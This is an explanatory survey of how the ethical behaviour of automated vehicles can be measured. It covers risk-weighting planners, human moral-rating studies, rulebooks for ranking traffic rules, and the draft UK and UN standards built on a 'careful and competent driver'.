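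Path C shows a weakness in equality as a measure. Both people are worse off than on path B, but the gap between them is zero, so a vehicle scored only on equality would score best by taking path C. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. The combined cost mostly avoids the problem, since it is lower for C than for B only if $w_E$ is more than 4.5 times $w_B$.

### What the simulations found

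The team tested the ethical planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of driving problems. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were hand-made to be dangerous. The team compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and with a standard planner that did not explicitly account for risk. With equal weights, the 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were significantly lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, and the car's own risk was similar. But harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was about the same under both. The team attributes this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

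Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights estimated from a survey and ran each principle by itself. The table shows the total harm $H$ from all the simulated crashes. The figures for other road users include pedestrians and cyclists.

| What the planner minimises | Harm to own car's occupants | Harm to other road users | Of which pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
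| Gaps in risk only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest possible harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only (selfish) | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term (standard) | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to pedestrians and cyclists by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, whose occupants suffered 0.51 more. Subtracting the figures for pedestrians and cyclists shows that harm to other motorists rose by more than that, from 3.16 to 4.23.

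The fairness principles added little to this result. A planner that only minimised total risk protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well (1.58 against 1.50) and did slightly less harm overall. Most of the benefit came from counting other people's risk at all. The equality principle alone protected vulnerable road users better, but it raised harm to the car's own occupants by more than half compared with minimising total risk. The term meant to protect the worst-off, when used alone, was nearly as harmful as ignoring risk, probably because it didn't account for how likely a crash was.

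These totals are small. One person's harm in a crash is at most 1, so two or three bad crashes could account for the whole difference in harm to pedestrians and cyclists between the combined planner and the selfish one. The other road users also followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so some crashes happened that a real driver would have prevented. For the same reason, the team couldn't test the responsibility principle.

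The ceiling on risk made more difference to total harm. A ceiling of one in 100,000 reduced the combined planner's total from 15.21 to 12.00 and hardly changed the split between groups. A ceiling of one in a million gave a total of 12.73. Geisslinger suggests that a car that slows down or stops to avoid every small risk can get hit by simulated traffic that never brakes for it.

Comparing vehicles in this way requires a lot of driving or well-chosen scenarios. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners' paths were hard to tell apart in any one scenario, even though their totals differed. In some scenarios, however, the paths favoured by different principles were on average more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Those scenarios would be much more informative tests.

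### The danger as others see it

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that the Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the automated car's point of view. For example, if the car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in, it may correctly compute a low risk because its calculation includes its own plan. The other driver, who hasn't seen the car coming, can't predict what it will do and has good reason to feel in danger.

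Their planner therefore estimates two risks for each possible collision. The car's risk is based on its uncertainty about the other road user, and the other road user's risk is based on their likely uncertainty about the car. In 683 CommonRoad scenarios, the planner minimised the car's risk, the other road users' risk or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's risk, minimising the average lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. At a junction, for instance, the planner turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when it minimised only the car's risk, but waited for the vehicle to pass in the other two cases. Minimising only the other road users' risk put the car in significantly more danger without consistently protecting them any better.

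A planner that minimises an average will naturally score well on that average, so the modest disadvantage to the car is the more informative result. Tolksdorf and colleagues also had to set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because models of how people predict an automated car's behaviour are still at an early stage. The simulated traffic again did not react, so the tests did not capture swerving by surprised road users.

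The Munich planner's harm formula does account for differences in how badly each side would be hurt, contrary to one of their criticisms. It gives the cyclist a far greater change in speed than the car and uses separate constants for people unprotected by a vehicle. Their point about blind spots is sound, and it applies to benchmarks too. A tester who computed risk only from the car's own predictions could give a car a perfect score for cutting in on people who never saw it.

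Tolksdorf and colleagues also mention a published objection that the Munich team took some of its ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Paths A and B show that such conflicts do occur. The weights are there to balance opposing principles, so the conflict alone is not a flaw, but it means that much of the planner's ethics depends on weights whose values the team did not fix.

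Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the Munich definition of risk to train a driving system by trial and error. The system learned to drive efficiently while keeping the accumulated risk to everyone below a limit. They report that on recorded real traffic it reduced risk more than the systems they compared it with. The test was easier than real driving because the researchers used the paths that pedestrians and cyclists actually took, with some random noise added, as the system's predictions. A car on the road has to predict those paths without knowing them, and its predictions are least accurate for pedestrians and cyclists, whom this kind of planner is supposed to protect.

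### Whether a car can estimate harm in time

The Munich planner has to finish its calculations within a tenth of a second. On one core of a laptop processor, Geisslinger's prototype needed about 107 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users, plus 2.7 milliseconds for each path. Comparing 100 paths would therefore take nearly 0.4 seconds, about four times the limit. Faster code that evaluates paths in parallel could probably close that gap. In 2023 TUM said it had validated the software only in simulation and planned to try it on a research vehicle. Someone scoring recorded drives, by contrast, can spend hours on each one.

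Accurate risk estimates are harder to achieve, for testers as well as cars. The planner's collision probabilities cover only uncertainty about where road users will go next, not the chance that the car has failed to detect someone or misclassified them. Such errors led the Uber vehicle to kill Elaine Herzberg. If a benchmark used the car's own estimates, a pedestrian the car never detected would add nothing to the recorded risk. Geisslinger acknowledges that cars may detect some under-represented groups less reliably, so these errors could also be unfair. Testers can reduce the problem by tracking everyone with independent sensors and computing the risks themselves.

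The harm scale still involves choices. An impact likely to break a leg and one likely to kill can get the same $H$ if both would almost certainly cause a serious injury. Leaving out age satisfies the German ban on weighing personal features, but the same impact usually injures an eighty-year-old more severely than a thirty-year-old. A planner that ignores age and equalises their estimated risks therefore leaves the older person in more danger. Including age would correct the estimate, but the car would then treat people differently because of their age. The European recommendation to redress inequalities in vulnerability doesn't settle which approach is fairer.

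The estimates can still be good enough to compare vehicles. If a tester applies the same harm formula to two cars and one passes cyclists at the same speed but half the distance, errors in the formula are unlikely to reverse the ranking. Errors matter more when the tester weighs a cyclist's risk against a passenger's, because an error in either estimate can change which path looks better.

### Who sets the weights

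*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* does not set values for the weights or the ceiling. The Munich team wants all road users to settle them by social consensus, but also says that countries, cultures or even individuals may want different settings. Those two ideas conflict. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people want their own car to put its passengers first, so owners who could choose the weights might well choose selfish ones, and the pedestrians who bore the risk would have no say.

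In their book on self-driving cars, the philosopher Norbert Paulo and the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair write, "Like it or not, we the people have to decide" (quoted in Hölzer, 2025, *Enter Technico*). As with crash dilemmas, a public decision would give the weights authority without making them correct. A benchmark that took its weights from a survey and marked vehicles by the resulting total would again be scoring agreement with a majority, this time about how to trade one person's risk against another's.

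Choosing the principles raises the same difficulty as weighting them. Geisslinger considered ten and left several out. He rejected altruism, for example, because it requires knowing which road user is one's own car, and he follows Rawls in seeking rules that people would accept without knowing their own position. Someone who thinks that people who choose to travel by car should bear more of the risk would object to that starting point, and may not be satisfied by the small responsibility the planner assigns to motor vehicles.

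Ground truth is less of a problem here than in crash dilemmas, however, because much of the measurement doesn't need weights. How closely a car passes cyclists, how fast it passes them and how often it injures them are matters of fact. A tester can report the risk to each group separately and let readers choose the weights. Some comparisons also come out the same under any sensible weighting. A car that takes path C when path B is available puts both people at greater risk and benefits neither, so a tester can penalize it without deciding how much equality matters.

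Where the principles conflict, the tester can report how much the result depends on their weights. Path B is better than path A for anyone who gives equality more than a tenth of the weight they give total risk. One person could give equality a fifth of the weight of total risk and another could give it twice the weight of total risk, a tenfold difference, and both would choose B. If the cyclist had run a red light and both people considered her half responsible, the first would choose A and the second would still choose B.

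## Human ratings of everyday driving

Moral Machine respondents judged whom a car should kill, but researchers can also survey people about ordinary driving, such as how acceptable it is to speed up at a yellow light. Several researchers have kept human judgement as their evidence while changing what people judge and how they record it.

### The driver, the deed and the outcome

In a 2023 paper, Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević of North Carolina State University rejected the trolley format for studying moral judgement in traffic. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* gives their reasons. Like Himmelreich, they object that trolley cases ignore the everyday decisions that can lead to an emergency, such as whether to speed or run a red light. Trolley cases also leave out the driver's character and intentions.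 Most people would judge a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital differently from one fleeing a robbery, even if both drove the same way.

The team instead uses the Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model, a theory that people reach moral judgements by combining evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the deed and whether it follows the rules, and the consequences. Each evaluation corresponds to a tradition in moral philosophy. Virtue ethics emphasises character, deontology emphasises duties and rules, and consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism, emphasises outcomes.

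Each evaluation can be positive or negative, which gives eight combinations. The verdict is easy if a conscientious ambulance driver drives carefully and the patient recovers, because all three evaluations are positive. It is much harder if a drug dealer carefully drives a bleeding child to hospital, but the child dies. The model doesn't specify how much each evaluation counts, so researchers have to estimate this from people's ratings.

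### A yellow light on the way to school

*Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) was the first study to test the model on traffic. In one of its two stories, a parent who is late driving a child to school comes to a yellow light. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or accelerates to beat the red light. The child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other story, a man drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet. He is kind or hostile to a stray dog, obeys or ignores a stop sign, and delivers the cat safely or causes an accident.

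All participants had at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each read one randomly chosen version of each story and rated how morally acceptable the driver's action was, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"), first for them personally and then for society. The two ratings were so similar that the team averaged them. The team removed 32 people who had given the same answer to every item on a scale, which left 274 participants, or about 34 for each version of a story.

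Across the versions, obeying the traffic rule raised the rating by 2.73 points, and a good outcome raised it by 1.08. Good character raised it by about 2.1 points, a figure inferred from the test statistics. The three factors and the participants' moral leanings together explained about half of the variation in ratings in the yellow-light story, but only about 8% in the cat story. Chance alone could produce that 8%, and the team dropped the cat story from its later analysis.

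For the yellow light alone, Pflanzer and colleagues attribute 15% of the variation in ratings to character, 12% to the deed and 4% to the consequences. By the convention they use, 14% is a large effect and 6% is a medium one. The deed came slightly ahead of character in their significance tests, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The table gives the average ratings, combining good and bad outcomes.

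| | Stops at the yellow light | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Caring parent | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Abusive parent | 4.7 | 2.9 |

Stopping raised the rating by 3.2 points for a caring parent but only 1.8 for an abusive one. An accident lowered it by 2.1 points for the caring parent and 0.8 for the abusive one. The three evaluations therefore don't combine by simple addition, and a planner that gave rule-following one fixed weight could not reproduce these ratings.

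### What agreement among philosophers validates

Pflanzer and colleagues chose philosophers because they expected philosophers to hold well-defined moral theories. If utilitarians had given more weight to outcomes and deontologists more to rules, designers would have had to choose between the two theories. The team found no significant difference. In NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, Dubljević says that the philosophers "all reached the same conclusions", whatever their school, and that the findings can therefore be generalised.

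The data are only limited evidence that people from different moral schools agree about driving. A questionnaire and a clustering program sorted the participants into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. The virtue ethicists averaged 6.02 out of 7 on the questions about character and 5.93 on those about happiness and suffering, so many of them may have thought that everything mattered. The 37 deontologists were spread over eight versions of a story, with four or five per version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Similarity between schools also doesn't mean that individuals agreed. About half of the variation in the yellow-light ratings remained unexplained, and the team found more variation within the schools than between them.

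A larger follow-up, *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), strengthens one part of the claim and undermines another. About half of its 457 professional ethicists read slightly adapted versions of the same two stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated video clips. The three schools were now nearly equal in size, and the team again found no significant difference in how they weighed the factors. In a second study, 146 students watched five stories on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points each factor added to the rating (for students, their personal rating).

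| Factor | Ethicists, text | Ethicists, video | Students, 360-degree video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | +1.06 | +3.72 | +3.27 |
| Obeying the rule | **−1.37** | +1.66 | +0.88 |
| No collision | +1.97 | +0.13 | +0.73 |

Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rule as more acceptable than drivers who obeyed it. A year earlier, philosophers who read nearly the same text had strongly preferred the drivers who obeyed. Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen passing a stop sign as breaking a mere convention. Among ethicists who watched the videos, whether the car crashed had no detectable effect on ratings.

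Agreement among experts from rival schools is evidence that their judgement doesn't depend on which moral theory they hold. This would be useful if the judgement were stable, but a car trained on the 2025 ratings would learn that stopping is better, while one trained on the 2026 text ratings would learn the opposite. The method is not ready to supply a benchmark's ground truth until researchers can explain the reversal. Even a stable expert consensus would only be evidence of what people think is right, which may differ from what is right.

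The stories are particularly hard to apply to cars, partly because character had the most consistent effect in the follow-up and a driverless car has no character. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that driving style could stand in for it, since a car can seem aggressive or courteous in how it brakes or behaves at an intersection. That is plausible, but their stories established character through cruelty to a child or a dog, which has nothing to do with driving style.

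The second is the outcome. A parent who stops at a yellow light has made the same decision whether or not an accident follows, but an accident lowers the rating. Philosophers call this moral luck. If a tester scored cars with such ratings, identical decisions could get different scores. Pflanzer and colleagues recognise the problem and say people should judge a car's decision by its expected consequences. The simplest remedy would be to leave the outcome out of the story.

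### Weights from students' choices

In their study of drawings and animations, Gros and colleagues asked people how relevant various moral considerations were. In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) instead infer the weight of each consideration from people's choices. They want to build an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each action available to a car so that the car can choose the highest-scoring one.

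Researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students under 25, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant read descriptions of 24 pairs of outcomes and, for each pair, chose one outcome or neither. The outcomes varied in six attributes, each with four levels: physical harm, psychological harm, the harmed person's degree of responsibility for the danger, that person's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental damage.

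A discrete choice model then finds the weights that make the participants' choices most probable. An option's utility $U$ is the sum of the weights for its six attribute levels, plus a constant for its position in the pair. The probability of choosing A over B and the no-choice option 0 is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}+e^{U_0}}$$

Gros and colleagues fitted one set of weights for critical situations, in which both options involve severe injury or death, and another for non-critical situations, with minor injury at worst. The table, calculated from their weights, shows how much the utility changes when one attribute gets worse.

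| Change in the outcome | Non-critical | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| No injury to minor injury | −1.12 | – |
| Severe injury to death | – | −1.15 |
| No distress to severe trauma | −2.01 | – |
| Moderate distress to severe trauma | – | −0.55 |
| Person harmed is not responsible, instead of fully responsible | −0.49 | −1.89 |
| Person harmed is a child, instead of over 80 | −0.32 | −1.30 |
| Car commits a severe violation, instead of driving legally | −1.01 | −1.87 |
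| High environmental damage, instead of minimal | −0.66 | −0.60 |

The goal function uses these weights only to choose between options in the same category. If one option is critical and the other is not, it always picks the non-critical one. This rule is sensible, but the team based it on a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm dominated the choices. The main experiment included no such pairs.

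Within the critical category, the weights have a consequence that few participants would accept. Suppose that a car will kill someone if it stays in its lane, but will only injure him severely if it briefly enters a bus lane, which counts as a minor infraction. With everything else equal, the relevant weights are

$$U_{\text{stay}} = -0.70 + 0 = -0.70 \qquad U_{\text{bus lane}} = 0.45 - 1.71 = -1.26$$

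The car stays in its lane and the man dies, yet every participant said that physical harm should always be taken into account, while only 13% said the same about legality.

The problem here probably lies in the weights rather than the participants. A minor infraction has a heavier penalty (−1.71) than a moderate one such as speeding (−1.24), which makes little sense. In the critical model, 13 pairs of estimates were so strongly correlated that it was hard to separate them. Gros and colleagues removed or merged the worst of them before testing how well the model predicts choices, leaving about 14 weights instead of 23. They present the function as a first step, not a complete ethical engine for a car.

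The simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two options, compared with 50% for guessing. Disagreement among participants partly explains why it did no better. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. The team argues that the low agreement reflects real differences in values rather than careless answers. That is reasonable, but it means that a single function for "society" would misrepresent many people even on one campus. The team suggests fitting separate functions for groups of people who agree, and leaves open whose preferences should guide the car.

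Gros and colleagues also acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical, that the sample was Dutch and mostly students, and that participants wanted to see the situations rather than read about them. They add that the model treats each attribute separately, although some participants said a person's responsibility mattered less if the person was a child. They plan to show people the car's simulated decisions with the reasons for them, and to revise the function in response. Their plan includes a governance stage to keep the rules within the law.

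### Four paths past a slow cyclist

The supervisor that Suryana and colleagues built for overtaking a cyclist could detect that a plan was failing someone, but it couldn't say which new plan was best. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a way to choose. They start from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires a vehicle's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. If each party has one reason, the score of a path $T$ is

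$$S(T) = B(w)\sum_{i} w_i F_i(T)$$

$F_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well the path satisfies party $i$'s reason, averaged over every moment of the path. The weight $w_i$ is that party's share of influence. The balance factor $B$ is 1 if all parties have equal weight and 0 if any party has zero weight.

The case comes from a video in which Tesla's driving software stayed behind a cyclist on a road with double solid yellow lines, while a human driver broke the rule and overtook. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The three parties and their wishes are the same as for the supervisor, and the cyclist's comfort depends partly on how long a car stays close behind. The car can stay behind or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

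With equal weights, the small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Staying behind won only when the policymaker had much more weight than the others, and the large gap won when the cyclist had much more weight. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change the winner.

A simplified example shows how a method designed to respect the cyclist's reasons can favour the closest pass on an empty road. In the team's formulas, the policymaker's momentary score is $e^{-0.2d}$ when the car is $d$ metres over the line, and the cyclist's is the same when the car is $d$ metres too close. The driver's score decays as it did under the supervisor, and the cyclist's comfort decays in the same way. In the example, each plan lasts 20 seconds, and both the driver and the cyclist have run out of patience at the start. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ignores their impatience if the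 car overtakes.

| Plan | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap: 1 m over the line and 1 m too close, for 2 s | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 | **0.99** |
| Large gap: 2 m over the line, for 4 s | 0.93 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Stay behind | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Passing too close lowers the cyclist's score by less than 0.02, because it lasts only two seconds and the score averages it with 18 seconds in which nothing is wrong. In this example, leaving the large gap scores higher overall only if the cyclist's weight is more than about 2.6 times the policymaker's. Averaging therefore gives little weight to a brief danger, even though two seconds is long enough to hit someone. The Munich planner avoids this problem by using the highest risk along the path instead of the average.

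The result also depends on how a programmer turns each reason into a formula. Suryana and colleagues point out that a police officer might consider a car either legal or illegal, with nothing in between. If crossing the line at all reduces the policymaker's score for the whole path to 0, the large gap scores higher, 0.67 to 0.66, because crossing farther doesn't lower the policymaker's score any more.

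The balance factor does little to stop a designer from neglecting anyone, although that is its purpose. It depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. A designer could give the cyclist 1% of the weight and still get a clear winner. Only a weight of exactly zero has an effect, because every path then scores 0.

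The method is more useful for inspecting a car than for grading it. A regulator could work out which weights would justify the path a car takes, without seeing the company's source code. If a car repeatedly passed cyclists closely when it had room to leave a large gap, the regulator could ask the company to defend the weights this implies. Suryana and colleagues say the framework exposes such tensions and does not endorse breaking traffic rules.

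### Which objections to majority voting remain

These methods avoid some of the objections to the Moral Machine. Cars encounter yellow lights and slow cyclists every day, so judgements about them apply directly to ordinary driving. The scenarios used by Gros and colleagues are only partly of this kind, because 12 of the 30 are still choices between severe injuries and deaths. A scale from 1 to 10 also lets people rate two drivers equally, which the Moral Machine's forced choice between two groups of victims did not allow.

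Participants in the story and choice experiments still judged outcomes they knew for certain, whereas a car has to act on probabilities. Gros and colleagues' function gives weight to age, so a car that used it in an unavoidable crash would break the German rule against weighing personal features. Reason-based scoring does not use such features, but nobody asked policymakers, drivers or cyclists to rate the four paths. The team wrote the formulas itself, drawing on earlier studies of impatient drivers and of cyclists with a car behind them. It recommends that future studies ask people whether they feel a car has respected their reasons.

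Human ratings would be particularly useful for measuring how safe cyclists feel when a car overtakes them. If a cyclist says that a passing car frightened her, her fear is itself one of the harms a tester wants to measure, not just evidence of a moral fact she might have wrong, and she is the best witness to it. Her fear would count against the car even if most people watching a video of the same pass thought the gap was fine. A tester could ask cyclists how safe they felt when different cars overtook them, and compare their answers with the measured gaps and speeds.

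## Tests against legal duties and stated requirements

A regulator has to decide whether to allow a car on the road before any cyclist can report being frightened by how it passed them, so the regulator needs a standard that defines acceptable driving in advance. Human learners already face such a standard. They have to follow traffic law and satisfy an examiner, and public opinion of their driving doesn't affect the result. Several groups want to test automated vehicles in a similar way, against written duties or requirements.

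### A driving test for common sense

A driving test lasts less than an hour, and a learner may pass it without encountering a flooded road or a loose horse. In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas and colleagues point out that people presume, rightly or wrongly, that a human driver has enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test didn't cover. Nobody presumes this of automated vehicles, and the researchers think nobody should. They propose testing the vehicles' common sense directly, as part of testing whether the vehicles follow the rules of the road.

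Like crash dilemmas, the team's tests put a system in a difficult situation to see what it does, but they don't assume that one option must be right and the other wrong. The tester uses a hierarchy of preferences, which might put safety first, road rules second and the flow of traffic third. A car does well if it breaks a lower rule for the sake of a higher one at the right time and by the right amount.

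Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless dilemmas instilling human common sense aboard autonomous vehicles* describes a team that wants vehicles to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable (SPRUCE). A uniform vehicle treats situations alike if they seem alike. A comfortable one drives smoothly, physically and psychologically. An explainable one acts in ways that fit an understandable story of cause and effect.

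De Freitas and colleagues describe the test only at a high level, so the following example is invented. A fallen branch blocks the car's lane, and a solid line separates it from the oncoming lane. The tester first writes down the hierarchy, then runs the scene many times on a track or in simulation. In some runs the other lane is empty, in others a cyclist is approaching in it, and in others the branch is small enough to drive over. The tester records whether the car crosses the line, for how long, how hard it brakes and how much room it leaves the cyclist. A car that waits for the cyclist to pass and then crosses briefly does well. A car that stays behind the branch indefinitely fails, even though it obeys the law.

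Some of the six aims are easy to measure in such a test. An accelerometer can record how smooth the ride is, and the tester can check uniformity by comparing the car's behaviour in similar runs. But the aims can conflict. If the car's radar detects a child behind a hedge, the car should slow down. To a driver behind, though, the street looks the same as the last one, where the car didn't slow down, so the safer choice seems less uniform and less predictable. Safety should win here, but the list doesn't rank the aims, so a tester also needs the hierarchy.

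### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) expressed such a hierarchy mathematically in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They worked at nuTonomy and developed it for the company's self-driving cars. Two of them later helped propose the common-sense test.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function $r$ that assigns every possible outcome a number for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A rule for a 45 km/h speed limit could count the seconds a car spends above the limit, or it could multiply those seconds by the car's greatest excess speed. A car that drives at 50 km/h for 10 seconds scores 10 on the first measure and 50 on the second. A car that drives at 60 km/h for 4 seconds scores 4 and 60, so the choice of measure determines which car counts as the worse offender.

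The rulebook then ranks the rules. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if this condition holds:

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In other words, $x$ may break a rule more badly than $y$ only if $y$ breaks a more important rule more badly than $x$. When the rules form a single list from most to least important, this works like alphabetical order, with each rule mattering only when $x$ and $y$ tie on every rule above it. If a rulebook ranks danger above delay, no amount of delay can outweigh even a little danger, whereas enough delay could in a planner that adds up weighted penalties.

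Suppose, for example, that a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line into an empty lane. The car crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing it.

A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked. In another example from the paper, an obstacle partly blocks the lane and the car has four possible paths.

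| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | yes | no | yes | shortest |
| Squeeze past | no | no | yes | short |
| Cross the line | no | yes | no | long |
| Cross the line on a longer path | no | yes | no | longest |

The most important rule in this example is to get past the obstacle, and the least important is to keep the path short. Censi and colleagues do not rank staying in the lane against keeping clear of the obstacle. Every way past is therefore better than stopping, and the shorter crossing is better than the longer one, but squeezing past within the lane and crossing the line cannot be compared under this ranking. If someone later ranks clearance above lane keeping, crossing becomes the better choice, while the opposite ranking favors squeezing past.

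A tester therefore doesn't have to settle every disagreement about the rules before marking a car down for stopping or taking the longer path. But if the obstacle is a slow cyclist, the open question is the one that matters most to her. Censi and colleagues say that national regulations, based on public discussion, should ideally set the priorities. Developers could then add local rules, or learn details such as the usual clearance from local driving, with the safety rules still taking priority.

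Ranking rules strictly can make a car too cautious. Suppose the top rule is to minimise the chance of hitting a person. Driving slightly slower past a crosswalk nearly always lowers that chance, so the car would crawl past every crosswalk, however long the queue behind it. A threshold solves this problem if any chance below it counts as full compliance, but whoever sets the threshold then has to answer Himmelreich's question about crosswalks.

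A rulebook's priorities can also lead a car to act lawfully but wrongly. In one of the paper's examples, a car can hit an object in its own lane or swerve and hit an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook gives avoiding collisions that are the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. Suppose the object is a man who has stepped out illegally, and swerving would only scrape the side of a van. If these two rules are the only ones that apply, the car hits the man, because avoiding even a slight collision that is its fault takes priority over avoiding a fatal one that is not. Another of the paper's rules, which measures the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, would prevent this if it ranked above both. Censi and colleagues present their rulebooks as simplified illustrations, so the example is not evidence of how nuTonomy's cars would behave, but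 it shows that a car can comply fully with a rulebook whose priorities are wrong.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads of Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be. To get authorisation, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally.

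The Department for Transport included a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation paper of 17 June. The consultation ran until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), in a summary of correspondence with a parliamentary committee, reports that the full regulatory framework is expected in late 2027.

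The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone they consulted wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. The department now argues that this driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It rejects a higher standard because nobody has defined one and extra demands could delay vehicles that would save lives.

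Nobody has clearly defined the careful and competent driver either. When the department asked for evidence, it mostly received lists of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and avoiding harsh braking. Participants in its public workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition for automated lane-keeping systems, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

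The draft turns the lists of behaviour into ten principles. Vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, respond to hazards early, adapt to road and weather conditions, and behave predictably. They should also improve safety for everyone, take particular care around the road users most at risk, respond to the emergency services, stay within their design limits, and suit the territory where they operate. Under the last principle, comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and from sober, attentive, law-abiding drivers.

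None of the ten principles deals with crash dilemmas. The closest is a sentence in the sixth, which says that a vehicle should seek to minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur. Read literally, this favours hitting one person over hitting five. The sentence does not mention the victims' age or sex, which German law forbids a vehicle to consider.

The draft addresses fairness under the same principle, which states that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The imaginary fleet that cut road deaths from 100 to 60 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30 would probably fail. A fleet that left pedestrian deaths at 20 and gave the whole benefit to people in vehicles is harder to judge. It would not increase anyone's risk, but it would not improve road safety "for all", the goal in the principle's heading. The draft doesn't explain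 how large an increase must be to count as disproportionate.

The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, and collision figures arrive only after the secretary of state has had to decide on authorisation. The department therefore relies on behaviour, on the plausible but unproven reasoning that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. People and software fail in different ways, and a vehicle could show every listed behaviour during its assessment and later fail to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The Act partly guards against this by requiring the secretary of state to assess the fleet's actual performance every year.

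The draft also leaves out explainability, one of the six aims of the common-sense test, because the department thinks other parts of the regulatory framework can deal with it better. Without an explanation, assessors could still judge what a vehicle does, but they would find it harder to tell why.

### The United Nations regulation

New international rules use the same driver as their benchmark. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems. There are two regulations because countries belong to different agreements on vehicle standards.

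Regulation No. 185, which Britain plans to use in approving vehicles, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The Department for Transport quotes the regulation's general requirement that a system be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The system must also be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). These requirements concern the overall level of risk, so they would not settle a crash dilemma on their own. A fleet might meet them while shifting some danger from passengers to pedestrians.

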